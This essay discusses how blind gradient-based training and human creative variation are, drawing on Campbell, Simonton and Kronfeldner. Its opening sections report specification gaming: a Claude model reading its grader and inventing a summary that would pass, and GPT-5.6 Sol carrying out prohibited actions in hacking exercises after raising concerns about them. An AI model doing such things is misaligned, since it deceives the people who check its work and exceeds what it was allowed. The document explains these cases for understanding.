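# How blind is gradient-based search, and what that means for predicting unintended AI strategies

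## What search, variation and selection mean, and how AI models are trained

Developers train almost all current AI models by gradient-based search. A computer measures how well a model is doing, works out which small changes to the model's internal numbers would improve the measurement, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle very many times. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance. It is usually roughly what the developers wanted, but sometimes the model does well on the measurement in a way they did not want at all, and they would like to predict those cases.

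In 2016, the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. The program tried actions, the game's score served as its reward, and training made high-scoring actions more likely. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it still scored 20 percent higher than human players.

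The developers didn't predict that the boat would go in circles. They had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games, and they explained afterwards that they had expected a player's points to reflect how well the player was doing at finishing the race. Someone who knew that hitting targets earned points and that the targets reappeared might have guessed that going in circles could score well. Whether it would score better than racing is harder to predict, because that depends on how quickly the targets reappear and how tightly the boat can turn, and the easiest way to find out is to try. So someone could probably have given a rough warning beforehand, but probably couldn't have predicted that the boat would circle in this particular lagoon. OpenAI noted that the vast majority of humans would try to complete the course, which may be why nobody thought of the alternative.

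### Search, variation and selection

A search produces candidates and favours the better ones. Variation is the step that produces the candidates, which can be mutations in an animal's genes, ideas in a person's head, changes to a model's internal numbers or answers to a question. Selection is the step that keeps or strengthens some candidates and drops others.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates variation and selection with a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A safecracker who guesses whole combinations will have to try half of them on average, or fifty billion billion. Variation here is the choice of a combination, and selection is the test of whether it opens the door. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the safecracker can work on one dial at a time. Each dial then takes about fifty tries,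 so the whole job takes about five hundred.

Even with the clicks, the safecracker still guesses at each dial, turning through the settings without knowing which one will click. But selection now happens more often and on smaller pieces of the problem, so every later attempt starts from the dials that are already right. Simon thought this was typical. In his account, human problem solving mixes trial and error with selectivity, and the selectivity always comes from feedback, either from the paths a person has just tried or from experience with similar problems.

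However, the clicks give the safecracker information only about this lock. If the owner had wanted a different safe opened, the clicks would have led to the wrong contents just as quickly. This limit matters a great deal for AI training, because a search can get accurate feedback about its score without getting any about what its designers intended. The CoastRunners program, for example, got plenty of accurate feedback about points, but none about whether anyone wanted points without a race.

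### Three searches in the life of a language model

A language model goes through at least two searches before anyone uses it, and often carries out another while it works. They differ in what varies and what does the selecting.

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model. The model is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called parameters, or weights. During pretraining the model receives enormous amounts of text and, at each point in a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a recipe reads "bring the water to a", and the next word is "boil". If the model gave "boil" a low probability, it has a high loss on that example. Loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. Gradient descent then shifts all the parameters slightly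 in the direction that would have made "boil" more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In pretraining, the parameter values vary and the loss selects among them. The comparison with the safe is a bit strained here, because variation and selection are almost a single step. Training adjusts one model instead of scoring a thousand altered copies and discarding the bad ones. The gradient (a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little) determines each change before anyone has tried it.

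In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) calls learning from labelled examples "instructional", because the label supplies the correct output. He calls reinforcement learning "selectional", because, like natural selection, it needs to try a variety of alternatives and select among them by their consequences. Pretraining is mostly instructional, since the next word in the passage serves as the label. It is debatable whether "variation" is the right word for what happens in pretraining.

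The base model can continue a text, but it is not yet a dependable assistant or programmer, so developers improve it with reinforcement learning. They give the model a task, and its answers to the same task vary because it picks each word partly by chance. A grader scores the answers. In mathematics or programming, the grader can be a simple check, such as whether the code passes a set of tests. For tasks with no such check, it is often a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model's probabilities over its possible outputs its policy.

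Here the model's outputs vary, and selection is based on the grader's score. The gradient still does the strengthening, but it can only strengthen what the model has produced, because a trick the model never tries receives no score.

A grader also doesn't need to contain the right answer. Barto compares it to a film critic, who can pan a film without knowing what a better one would look like. This is a large part of why reinforcement learning is useful, since a program can learn to do things that nobody could have shown it. It is also why the boat could earn points by circling in the lagoon without anyone having to think of that strategy or approve of it. Barto adds that the alternatives need not be random and can be very sophisticated, and that the process has to be "blind" only in the sense that some doubt remains, before each trial, about how it will turn out. That is a weak requirement.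 A language model begins reinforcement learning with what it learned in pretraining, so its first attempts at a mathematics problem are already far better than random strings of symbols.

In-context search happens later, while the model is working on a task, and does not change its parameters. The model writes out possible approaches, judges them and revises them before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube". A model that reasoned first proposed a pencil, then coffee beans, then a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Its reasoning was slightly muddled, since it wrote that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well" while rejecting them, but it reached the right answer. The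 three objects were the candidates, and the model selected among them by judging how well each fitted the clues.

In other tasks the model has more reliable evidence than its own judgement. It can run the code it has written and look at the errors, and sometimes it can even read the grader. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes an experiment that gave models a batch of small office tasks in separate files, with one file left empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, noticed that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing. It opened the grading code, saw that the code checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Claude could work out that an invented summary would pass before writing one, whereas the boat had to reach the lagoon by chance during training before the score could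 reward it.

### Specification gaming, plain errors and welcome surprises

The boat and the invented summary are both cases of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up and placing the block is fairly difficult, so the arm flipped it upside down instead, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use a similar test, under which an action must score highly and not be what developers or users intended. Much of the training literature calls this "reward hacking", though some writers use that name only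 for what happens during training.

A plain error is unwanted and also scores badly, as it would if the boat had run into a wall and stayed there. Further training will often remove an error, because the search has not yet got far enough. In specification gaming the search has succeeded in raising the score, so more training on the same score can entrench the behaviour further. Krakovna and colleagues therefore blame the description of the task rather than the learning algorithm, and they point out that a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

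The score alone can rank a program that games the specification above a correct one. In another of their tests, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models programming problems in which one of the automatic checks expected a wrong output. A correct program fails that check, so a program that passes every check has gamed the specification.

Welcome surprises are harder to separate from gaming. In 2016 DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, astonished experts with Move 37 of a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. As a product of search, Move 37 was much like the lagoon, an option that people had overlooked and that did very well on the stated measure. The difference is that AlphaGo's designers really did want it to win at Go. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) compares Move 37 with the exploitation of simulator bugs, and concludes that a system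 can tell the two kinds of result apart only if it understands what its user intends. Krakovna and colleagues go further and place such solutions on a spectrum, with no objective way to distinguish them.

Some real cases fall in the middle of that spectrum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions language models that learn to write long explanations because the grader associates length with quality. Some of those explanations are presumably better for being longer. The book recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the training reward, which makes sense because the reward can rise whether the answers are improving or only getting longer.

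Behavior can count as specification gaming even if it surprises no one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues planted the loopholes in their eight test settings themselves, so they knew what to look for, and every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. A model can also game a specification while knowing what people want. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its evaluations without prompting any model to cheat. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or taking an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in hacking exercises and then carried them out anyway.

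### What the search has to go on, and what the developers know

The question of how "blind" AI training is can therefore mean two things. The first is how strongly information about success shapes the candidates before anyone scores them. The second is how much developers can tell, before or during training, about the solutions the search will reach. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about the first question in relation to human creativity since 1960, when the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that new ideas arise blindly and that people sort them afterwards.

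How well informed a search is and how well an observer can predict its result are separate questions, as Simon's safe shows. A safecracker who guesses at random, with no clicks to help, is running about as badly informed a search as possible. The owner, who knows the combination, can still predict the final setting if the guessing ever succeeds. When the safecracker can hear every click, the search is quick and well guided, but an onlooker who has never seen the combination still can't say where the dials will stop.

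Developers who train a model by gradient descent are often more like the onlooker than the owner. They chose the score, but they have not worked out everything that would do well on it. For CoastRunners, most of the information that could have warned them was in the game itself, such as where the targets were and how soon they came back. Knowing more about the learning algorithm would have helped with the narrower question of whether training was likely to find the lagoon.

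## The view that creative variation is blind

Campbell published his theory in 1960 in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. He thought that new knowledge of every kind comes from producing trials without knowing which will succeed, and then keeping the ones that do. He later applied the idea even more widely. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, he and Bickhard recommend this form of explanation for "phenomena of fit" in general, which roughly means any case where one thing has come to suit another. Since the 1980s Campbell's main defender among psychologists has been Dean Keith Simonton of the University of California, Davis, who also put the theory into mathematical form.

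### Why discovery needs trials that can fail

Thomas Edison knew that a filament for the electric lamp had to last, among other requirements, and he could tell when a material failed, but he didn't know which material would succeed. Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, mentions that Edison tested hundreds.

Campbell argues that greater intelligence would not have let Edison skip the testing altogether. If he had already known which material would work, choosing it would have used his knowledge without adding to it. Since he didn't know, he had to test materials that might fail, however carefully he chose them.

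The argument also answers a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, that inquiry seems unnecessary if you already know the answer and impossible if you don't know what you are looking for. Campbell's searcher needs a way to recognise a good answer but doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. Simon's safecracker, for example, could hear a click without knowing which setting would produce it.

Scientists' accounts of their work fit this view. Michael Faraday wrote that even in the most successful cases, less than a tenth of an investigator's suggestions, hopes and preliminary conclusions work out. The philosopher Alexander Bain, whom Campbell quoted at length, concluded in 1855 that inventors depend so much on chance that they can only "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments".

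### Where shortcuts come from

Edison did not test every substance on Earth. People use expertise, analogies and rules of thumb, which make them more likely to think of good candidates. That looks like a serious problem for a theory of blind trials.

Campbell discussed the Logic Theorist, a program that Simon and his colleagues wrote in the 1950s to prove theorems in logic. Its rule of thumb was to keep and build on a change only if the change made a formula more similar to the one it was trying to prove. This greatly reduced the number of formulas to try. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell as saying that such a rule is "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort" and so cannot explain what is new in a solution. The program still had to generate alternatives blindly within the smaller space that the rule left open. The rule also prevented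 it from finding any proof whose first step made the formula less similar to the target.

Campbell argued that the rule itself came from earlier trials. Heylighen (1991) generalizes this in *The Principle of Blind Variation*. A person's expectations about what will solve a practical problem come from the successes and failures they remember. On this view, any apparent foresight ultimately comes from guesses that someone, or some ancestor, once made.

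Heylighen calls this a postulate and justifies it by simplicity, since without it we would need some other source for the foreknowledge, such as design by God. That is a good reason to expect a history of success and failure behind any useful shortcut, but it doesn't establish that every step in that history was blind.

Campbell can be right about where guidance comes from even if a particular search today is heavily guided. An experienced electrician might find a fault on the second try when an apprentice would need twenty. Her skill may well have come from years of trial and error, but it now guides her and shortens her search. The philosophers Stein and Lipton, in *Where Guesses Come From*, accept that rules of thumb direct much human guessing, and still defend the comparison with evolution.

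### "Unjustified" trials and Popper's conjectures

In 1960 Campbell described blind trials without strictly defining them. Simonton quotes the two requirements Campbell gave. The trials should be independent of the conditions in which they occur, and a correct trial should be no more likely than a particular incorrect one, nor more likely at one point in the series than at another.

Neither condition requires all trials to be equally likely, because some wrong answers can be much more common than others. The trials don't have to be random either. Someone who has lost a ring in a field might search it strip by strip in a fixed order, and the strip with the ring would be no more likely to come early than late.

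The second condition is still stricter than Campbell's argument needs. Edison was presumably more likely to try a promising fibre than an icicle, which alone could violate the condition. In 1974 Campbell tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", a word that goes back to Plato's discussion of knowledge as justified true belief. A trial is unjustified if the person doesn't yet have enough grounds to know that it will succeed. A doctor who prescribes a drug that helps six patients in ten has a good reason for choosing it, but her choice is still unjustified in this sense because she doesn't know whether it will help this patient.

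The new word never caught on, and people kept using "blind." Critics have taken "blind" in at least three senses, so some of the later dispute is about what the word means.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, held a similar view. He thought scientists advance by proposing bold conjectures and then trying to refute them. He also thought all organisms, "from the amoeba to Einstein" (quoted in The New York Review of Books), solve problems by trial and error. He and Campbell corresponded in the 1960s, and Campbell developed his view further in an essay for a 1974 volume on Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* credits Campbell with coining that name for the attempt to understand knowledge in evolutionary terms.

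Popper changed his mind about how random conjectures are. *Popper's Darwinian Analogy* (Nanay, 2011) shows that until the early 1960s Popper compared them to purely accidental mutations. By 1965 he wrote that trial and error does not use "completely chance-like or random trials", because an organism learns from its mistakes and makes some trials less frequent. Nanay thinks the philosopher Imre Lakatos probably influenced Popper, since Lakatos had argued that a scientific research programme develops in response to the objections it meets. Popper did not use the word "blind" consistently. In a 1973 lecture he said that conjectures are not blind, but in a reply to critics that year he described them as blind, adding that they could still be directed at a goal.

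Nanay also explains how a search can acquire a direction even when no single variation has one. Suppose a twelve-foot animal has offspring that are ten, twelve and fourteen feet tall, and only the tallest survives. The survivor's offspring are then twelve, fourteen and sixteen feet tall. The variation is still two feet either way, but it starts from a higher point. Mutations can therefore be accidental and still depend on what survived earlier, which is why a long series of blind steps can look planned.

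### Simonton's measures

In defending Campbell's theory, Simonton made two changes that attracted criticism Campbell's own version could have avoided. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that these changes were "clearly unwarranted". He called the theory Darwinian, although Campbell's article did not cite Darwin and Bain had published a similar theory four years before *On the Origin of Species*. He also equated blind variations with random ones, although Campbell never required variations to be random.

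Simonton's formal version describes each idea with three numbers between 0 and 1, called p, u and v. The initial probability that the idea comes to mind is p, which is 1 for an idea that occurs immediately and near 0 for one that arrives only after a long break from the problem. The idea's final utility is u, such as the share of Edison's requirements that a filament meets. The thinker's foreknowledge of that utility before trying the idea is v, which is 0 for complete ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess, and 1 if the thinker already knows the utility.

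James Watson's work on DNA illustrates v. Watson used molecular models to work out how the four bases (the chemical units that carry the genetic code) fit together. According to Simonton, he knew that one of four arrangements had to work but not which, so his foreknowledge was about 0.25 for each. He could have raised it substantially by using Chargaff's rules, a known regularity in the amounts of the bases, but he didn't.

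An original idea is one with a low p, and a surprising idea is one with a low v. Simonton defines an idea's creativity as originality times utility times surprise, and its sightedness as the product of the three numbers themselves:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

s = p × u × v

| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity c | Sightedness s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use of a known formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
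| Unusual hunch that works well | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Fairly obvious hunch that works perfectly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Complete accident that works perfectly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the unusual hunch, c is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, and s is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. In the fairly obvious case, the thinker has the same foreknowledge, but the idea comes to mind much more readily, so it is less original and more sighted. Here c and s are equal, and Simonton uses this case to show that an idea can be partly guided and partly blind.

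Once someone confirms that an accidental idea works, the idea moves from the last row of the table to the first. That person now knows its value and will think of it immediately next time, so p, u and v are all 1 and repeating the idea is no longer creative.

Sightedness can be low even when someone knows whether an idea is useful, because it also falls when the idea is useless or rarely comes to mind. A physicist who knows that perpetual motion machines can't work, and so never considers building one, has a v of 1 for that idea, but p and u are both 0, so s is 0 too. In 2013 Simonton defined blindness as 1 − s, which would make this well-informed rejection totally blind. In his 2022 version blindness depends on v alone, which seems clearly better and is closer to what Campbell meant by "unjustified".

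### Four kinds of blind variation

When the thinker's foreknowledge is near zero, p and u can take any values, and Simonton picks out the four extremes.

He calls it problem finding when an idea comes readily to mind and then fails. In his example, a scientist makes a firm prediction from a well-established theory, and the prediction turns out to be wrong. Beforehand, the prediction would have looked like ordinary expertise. The scientist learns from its failure that there is a problem to work on.

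A lucky guess also comes readily to mind, but it succeeds. In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), Simonton describes a gambler who bets all their money on their birth year at roulette and wins. Only v distinguishes this gambler from an expert, because both went straight to the right answer, but the expert knew beforehand that it was right.

Tinkering produces unlikely ideas that are mostly useless, as when someone plays around at a piano with nothing particular in mind. But because the person isn't filtering out ideas that seem bound to fail, as an expert would, they occasionally find a good one that the expert would have wrongly rejected. This is Simonton's last kind, a creative success, which is an unlikely and useful idea whose value nobody knew in advance. Since tinkering and creative success differ only in u, the person can't tell which is happening until they test the idea.

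A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier shows the difference between routine and creative solutions. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. Some used a fairly obvious solution and tied an extension cord to one of them. A less obvious solution, which worked equally well, was to tie pliers to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. People usually needed a hint to think of this, and those with experience of ordinary pendulums were no more likely to think of it.

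### Whether the theory is true by definition

One factor in Simonton's formula for creativity is 1 − v, where v is how much the thinker already knows about whether the idea will work. No idea can score higher than 1 − v, so an idea the thinker already knows will work has zero creativity. Blindness means a low v, so the claim that highly creative ideas are blind follows from the formula, and no experiment could contradict it.

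Simonton largely accepts this. In his slides, *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, he calls the claim "necessarily true" and partly comparable to "all bachelors are unmarried men", but argues that the definitions have less obvious consequences. He generated 10,000 imaginary ideas with different values of p, u and v and plotted their creativity against their sightedness. The highly sighted ideas all had low creativity, while the creativity of the unsighted ones ranged from very low to very high. It follows algebraically from the definitions that c can never exceed (1 − √s)², which is the upper edge of the plot. The fairly obvious hunch in the table, which scores 0.25 on both measures, is therefore as creative as an idea of that sightedness can be.

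On this view, blindness is necessary for high creativity but far from sufficient. It is still an empirical question what proportion of blind ideas are creative, and whether that proportion varies between people and fields. These are reasonable questions, but they presuppose the disputed claim that creativity needs blindness.

In 2013 Simonton also tried removing v from both formulas, to show that he had not added it to get the result. Creativity becomes (1 − p)u and sightedness becomes pu, and the two still move in opposite directions. This inverse relationship is still built into the formulas, now through p, because the two always add up to u.

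Simonton's better reply is that other people define creativity in much the same way for their own reasons. The US Patent Office requires an invention to be new, useful and nonobvious, and the philosopher Margaret Boden requires a creative idea to be novel, valuable and surprising. But the Patent Office asks whether an invention would be obvious to other people with ordinary skill in the field, while v measures what the inventor knew. Suppose an engineer thinks of a strange new kind of bridge and, before building anything, proves by calculation that it will stand. Her colleagues are astonished, and she could probably get a patent, but after that proof Simonton's formula gives the design almost no creativity. He could reply that the blind part came earlier, when she had thought of the design but not yet done the calculation. That may be true, but it is a claim about how engineers work and needs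 evidence.

Campbell's original claim was of this second sort. Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* quotes a defence that calls it "clearly not analytic", meaning not true by definition. Knowledge could conceivably grow through prayer, or through the mind passively absorbing associations from experience, as many English-speaking philosophers used to believe. Campbell said it doesn't, and he could have been wrong. Simonton made the theory more precise, but in doing so he made its central claim follow from his definitions.

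### The equal-odds rule and other tests

For many years the theory's best-known numerical prediction was Simonton's equal-odds rule, that a creator's hit rate does not depend on how much they produce. If a composer writes 50 pieces and 5 become famous, one who writes 200 should have about 20 famous ones. The reasoning was that if creators can't tell in advance which works will succeed, they can't improve their odds and can get more hits only by producing more.

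There is decent evidence that people who produce more also produce more good work. Simonton cites a 2015 brain-imaging study by Rex Jung and colleagues that found a high correlation between the quality of people's ideas and the number they produced. He also compares his rule to the "random impact rule" of Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016), who found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. But that rule only describes when a hit comes, so two scientists could both follow it but have very different hit rates.

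A constant hit rate is a much stronger claim than a link between quantity and quality. If a composer doubles her output from 50 pieces to 100 and her hits rise from 5 to 8, she has more hits but a lower hit rate. Simonton had assumed that the two claims were equivalent, but he now accepts that Boris Forthmann and colleagues proved him wrong in 2021. Other studies had already challenged the rule, including one by Richard Hass and Robert Weisberg on the careers of two American songwriters.

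Simonton now says that the rule was never a fair test of Campbell's theory. Campbell was writing about trials inside a person's head, whereas a finished symphony contains many ideas that have already survived selection, and its fame depends on other people's judgement. This is a sensible point, but it means that evidence about the rule neither supports nor refutes the theory, which therefore loses its most precise prediction.

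The remaining predictions are looser. A person working blindly should produce many ideas that fail, their ideas should not get steadily better or worse, and they should sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. Simonton finds both the many failed ideas and the returns to earlier ones in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. He says the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people typically got their best ideas on the first try.

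Simonton also excludes algorithms that start with a rough value and revise it repeatedly, using the error in each attempt to improve the next. He says that these revisions "cannot count as independent blind variations". Gradient descent works in much this way, so even the leading defender of blind variation would probably not describe pretraining as a series of blind trials.

For human creativity, these tests can't easily distinguish a nearly blind search from a moderately well-guided one. Someone with a foreknowledge of 0.6 would also fail often and sometimes go back to an earlier idea. Simonton asks for a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes, since a few famous cases can illustrate the theory without confirming it. To measure how blind the searches were, the records would also have to show what people expected of each idea before they tried it.

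## The view that creative variation is guided

Campbell's critics accept that most new ideas fail, but they object to his further claim that ideas arise independently of what would make them succeed. In their view, people working on a problem draw on what they already know about it, so useful ideas occur to them more often than chance would predict. A cook whose sauce is too thin will think of adding flour or boiling it down, and probably won't think of ingredients that couldn't thicken it.

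The psychologist Robert Sternberg made this objection in 1998, in a paper on whether variation is blind or sighted. In *Creativity and Sightedness* (2015), Simonton takes the word "sightedness" from Sternberg and concedes that "blindness" is bound to cause misunderstanding. Subrata Dasgupta argued against blind variation in 2004, using episodes from the careers of the engineer James Watt, the physicist Jagadish Chandra Bose and Picasso, and he continued his criticism in 2010 and 2011. In *Against Evolutionary Epistemology* (1980), the philosopher Thagard attacked the comparison with evolution more broadly. He thought the similarities between the development of species and of scientific theories were superficial.

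The psychologist Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, connects the objection to how memory works. One thing can remind a person of another that shares its features, even if they have never noticed the connection, so people don't need to generate huge numbers of ideas and hope that one works. Her example is a designer who can't think of a new kind of chair, goes home and throws beanbags to his baby. The next day he realises that if a small beanbag fits the shape of a hand, a big one could fit a whole body. The game was a coincidence, but it helped him only because he knew what a chair has to do.

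### Evidence from experts, discoveries and experiments

The philosopher Kronfeldner (2009) gives the most careful version of the argument in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*. She draws partly on studies Sternberg reviewed in 1998, in which experts usually outperformed novices on problems that call for some creativity.

The guided view predicts this result, but the result is weak evidence on its own. An expert could think of the same ideas as a novice and reject the bad ones sooner. Expertise would then improve selection and leave variation unchanged. To tell whether this is happening, researchers would need to compare the ideas that experts and novices have before either group rejects any.

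Knowledge of a field also doesn't always help. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive-Search Processes, and Creativity* analysed 230 solutions from a science contest platform. Among people who searched in a focused way, those whose expertise lay further from the field tended to produce more creative solutions. These outsiders had expertise of their own to draw on, so they weren't necessarily searching blindly. Expertise can also make answers less original. *If Experts Converge on the Same Answer are they Less Creative* (Gabora, 2011) describes a paradox in which experts all reach the same best answer and therefore rate no higher than beginners by a standard that requires originality.

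Kronfeldner's main historical case is the German chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in the 1860s that the benzene molecule forms a ring. Kekulé already knew a great deal of chemistry, including how benzene behaves, and this knowledge helped produce the idea, which popular accounts often attribute to a dream. He used the same knowledge to judge whether the idea was right. His knowledge didn't determine the answer, because some of it might have needed revising, and coincidences probably played a part too. Kronfeldner thinks such coincidences help explain why a guided idea can still feel sudden and surprising.

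Nobody knows exactly what happened in Kekulé's mind, and Simonton had already objected that Dasgupta's three cases were too few to support a general conclusion. Kronfeldner therefore also looks at mental processes that psychologists have studied. One is spreading activation, in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. Simonton had described it as blind, but the psychologists Schooler and Dougal pointed out that its direction depends on what the person was thinking about and how their knowledge is organised. For example, someone who thinks of a beach is more likely to move on to sand and then glass than to income tax.

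Computer programs provide some further evidence that creative variation is guided. According to Margaret Boden, even EURISKO, a program meant to make discoveries in many fields, needed a lot of specialist knowledge to avoid generating masses of nonsense. The artist William Latham used a program that imitates mutation and natural selection, but he restricted it to forms with some aesthetic structure. Programs restricted in this way produce less radical variants, but an artist can develop them step by step, which is closer to how people usually treat their best ideas.

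Accidental discoveries are harder for Kronfeldner to explain. Alexander Fleming wasn't looking for penicillin when he found it, so the problem can't have guided him to it. She replies that his training made him more likely to recognise that what he saw was useful. That is plausible, but she acknowledges that her reply works only if recognising a discovery is part of forming the hypothesis. If it is part of selection instead, Fleming's training may have improved only his selection.

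### Three meanings of "blind"

Kronfeldner thinks much of the dispute comes from using "blind" for three different things. She calls variation random if every candidate is equally likely. It is undirected if a candidate's chance of appearing does not depend on whether it would succeed, which is what biologists mean by "blind". It is unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether the candidate will succeed, which is what Campbell meant by "blind" from 1974 on.

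Lottery players choose birthdays much more often than other numbers, so their choices aren't random. They are still undirected, because the winning numbers have no influence on which tickets people buy. Mutations are also nonrandom but undirected. Some parts of the genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light can raise the rate, but a mutation isn't more likely to occur because it would be useful.

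The philosopher Elliott Sober gives a precise definition. Suppose a gene has two forms, A and a. Mutation towards a is directed if

P(A → a) > P(a → A), because w(a) > w(A)

Here P is the probability of each mutation and w is fitness, or roughly how well carriers of that form survive and reproduce. The word "because" means that the difference in fitness must cause the difference in probability. The mutation from A to a could be ten times as frequent as the reverse, and a could also be the fitter form, but the mutation is still undirected if chemistry alone explains the difference in rates.

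In 1972 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin expressed a similar idea, calling variation and selection "decoupled" when the factors that produce variants are unrelated to the factors that decide which ones survive. Kronfeldner treats coupling as a scale from zero to 100 percent. At 100 percent, every candidate would succeed, so selection would eliminate none. She places the French naturalist Lamarck at 100 percent because he thought that the environment directly produces the features an organism needs.

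| Case | Coupling | Undirected? | Unjustified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic mutation, on the standard view | None | Yes | Yes |
| Kekulé's idea of a ring | Partial | No | Yes |
| Use of a formula already known to work | Total | No | No |

An idea is "undirected" only if prior knowledge made it no likelier to work, but it is "unjustified" whenever that knowledge fell short of guaranteeing that it would work. Campbell could therefore call Kekulé's idea blind because Kekulé didn't know that it would work, and a critic could call it guided because his knowledge of chemistry made it likelier to work. They would disagree only about the word, not about what happened. Kronfeldner concludes that large parts of the debate are "much ado about nothing".

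She prefers the biologists' meaning because a theory that compares ideas with mutations shouldn't redefine "blind" to make the comparison work. This is a good argument against Simonton's work from his Darwinian period, but a weaker one against Campbell's 1960 article, which didn't cite Darwin.

### Constraints left by past selection

Past selection can also make some candidates more likely than others. Kronfeldner does not count this as coupling, because coupling has to come from the conditions that are selecting now. In her example, an animal lineage that has already evolved half a wing can later evolve a full wing, but not an arm in the same place. Biologists call this a developmental constraint.

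For a giraffe, the products of past selection are easy to separate from the present selecting conditions. The trees it feeds from affect which giraffes survive, but earlier selection among giraffes didn't produce the trees. A chemist's knowledge is both. It has survived earlier tests, so it is a product of past selection, like the half-wing. She also uses it to judge new ideas, so it is part of the present selecting conditions, like the trees. Kronfeldner says that when this knowledge shapes her next idea, it acts as a constraint and as coupling at the same time.

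This seems right for many cases, but it doesn't follow from the fact that someone uses the same knowledge to produce and judge an idea. Suppose a chef has spent twenty years cooking for people who love salt, so he both thinks of salty dishes and approves of them. If he moves to a hospital where patients must avoid salt and still thinks of salty dishes first, his ideas are shaped by his past rather than by the present requirement. To know whether there is coupling, we need to know whether the ideas would change if the requirement changed.

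### Attempts to reconcile guidance with blindness

Defenders of blind variation mostly accept that knowledge guides ideas, and they have argued in three ways that this is compatible with their theory. Kronfeldner's *Guided variation* (2011) concludes that these arguments "either fail or end up in rather trivial claims".

Popper and Campbell relied on what Kronfeldner calls selectionist compatibility, the idea that even well-guided people make mistakes and so still have to test their ideas and drop the bad ones. Kronfeldner agrees, but thinks that this reduces the theory to the claim that ideas can fail. That claim rules out a God-like creator who never errs and a mind that passively copies its surroundings, but it doesn't explain how people come up with ideas. Her criticism is a little hard on Campbell, because the passive mind once had serious defenders, but it is fair when applied to the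 current debate, in which nobody denies that people have to test their ideas.

Bias compatibility is the argument that biological variation is also biased by its history, so bias in human ideas doesn't set them apart from it. Stein and Lipton defend a version of this argument, comparing the rules of thumb that guide new ideas to a half-wing that later variation builds on. Kronfeldner replies that past selection explains why a chemist has her knowledge, but that using it to form today's idea is coupling. Campbell had also argued that any guidance comes from earlier processes, at least one of which was blind. Kronfeldner answers that blindness at another stage doesn't make the formation of hypotheses blind.

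The third argument, hidden chaos, goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who suggested in 1908 that the unconscious mind combines ideas blindly. A person's knowledge might determine which ideas the mind combines, but not how it combines them. Simonton developed this into a theory in 1988. Poincaré's idea could explain why people sometimes suddenly find a solution after a break, but he admitted he had no evidence for it.

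Experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues in 1995 favour a different explanation. If the unconscious mind were shuffling ideas during a break, a longer break should make a solution more likely, but they found that the length of the break alone made no such difference. Solutions became considerably more likely only when people had first got stuck and then came across a useful clue during the break. As Kronfeldner says, this leaves little reason to assume hidden shuffling, though it doesn't disprove it.

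Kronfeldner also thought Simonton had given up the argument. By 1999 he was using "blindness" to mean only a lack of foresight, and in 2005 he announced that he would "drop the explicit BVSR model" (blind variation and selective retention). She called this his final withdrawal. But in 2007, as Gabora recounts, he defended the theory again, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as evidence. He was still working on its formal definitions in 2022.

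### Whether ideas compete with each other

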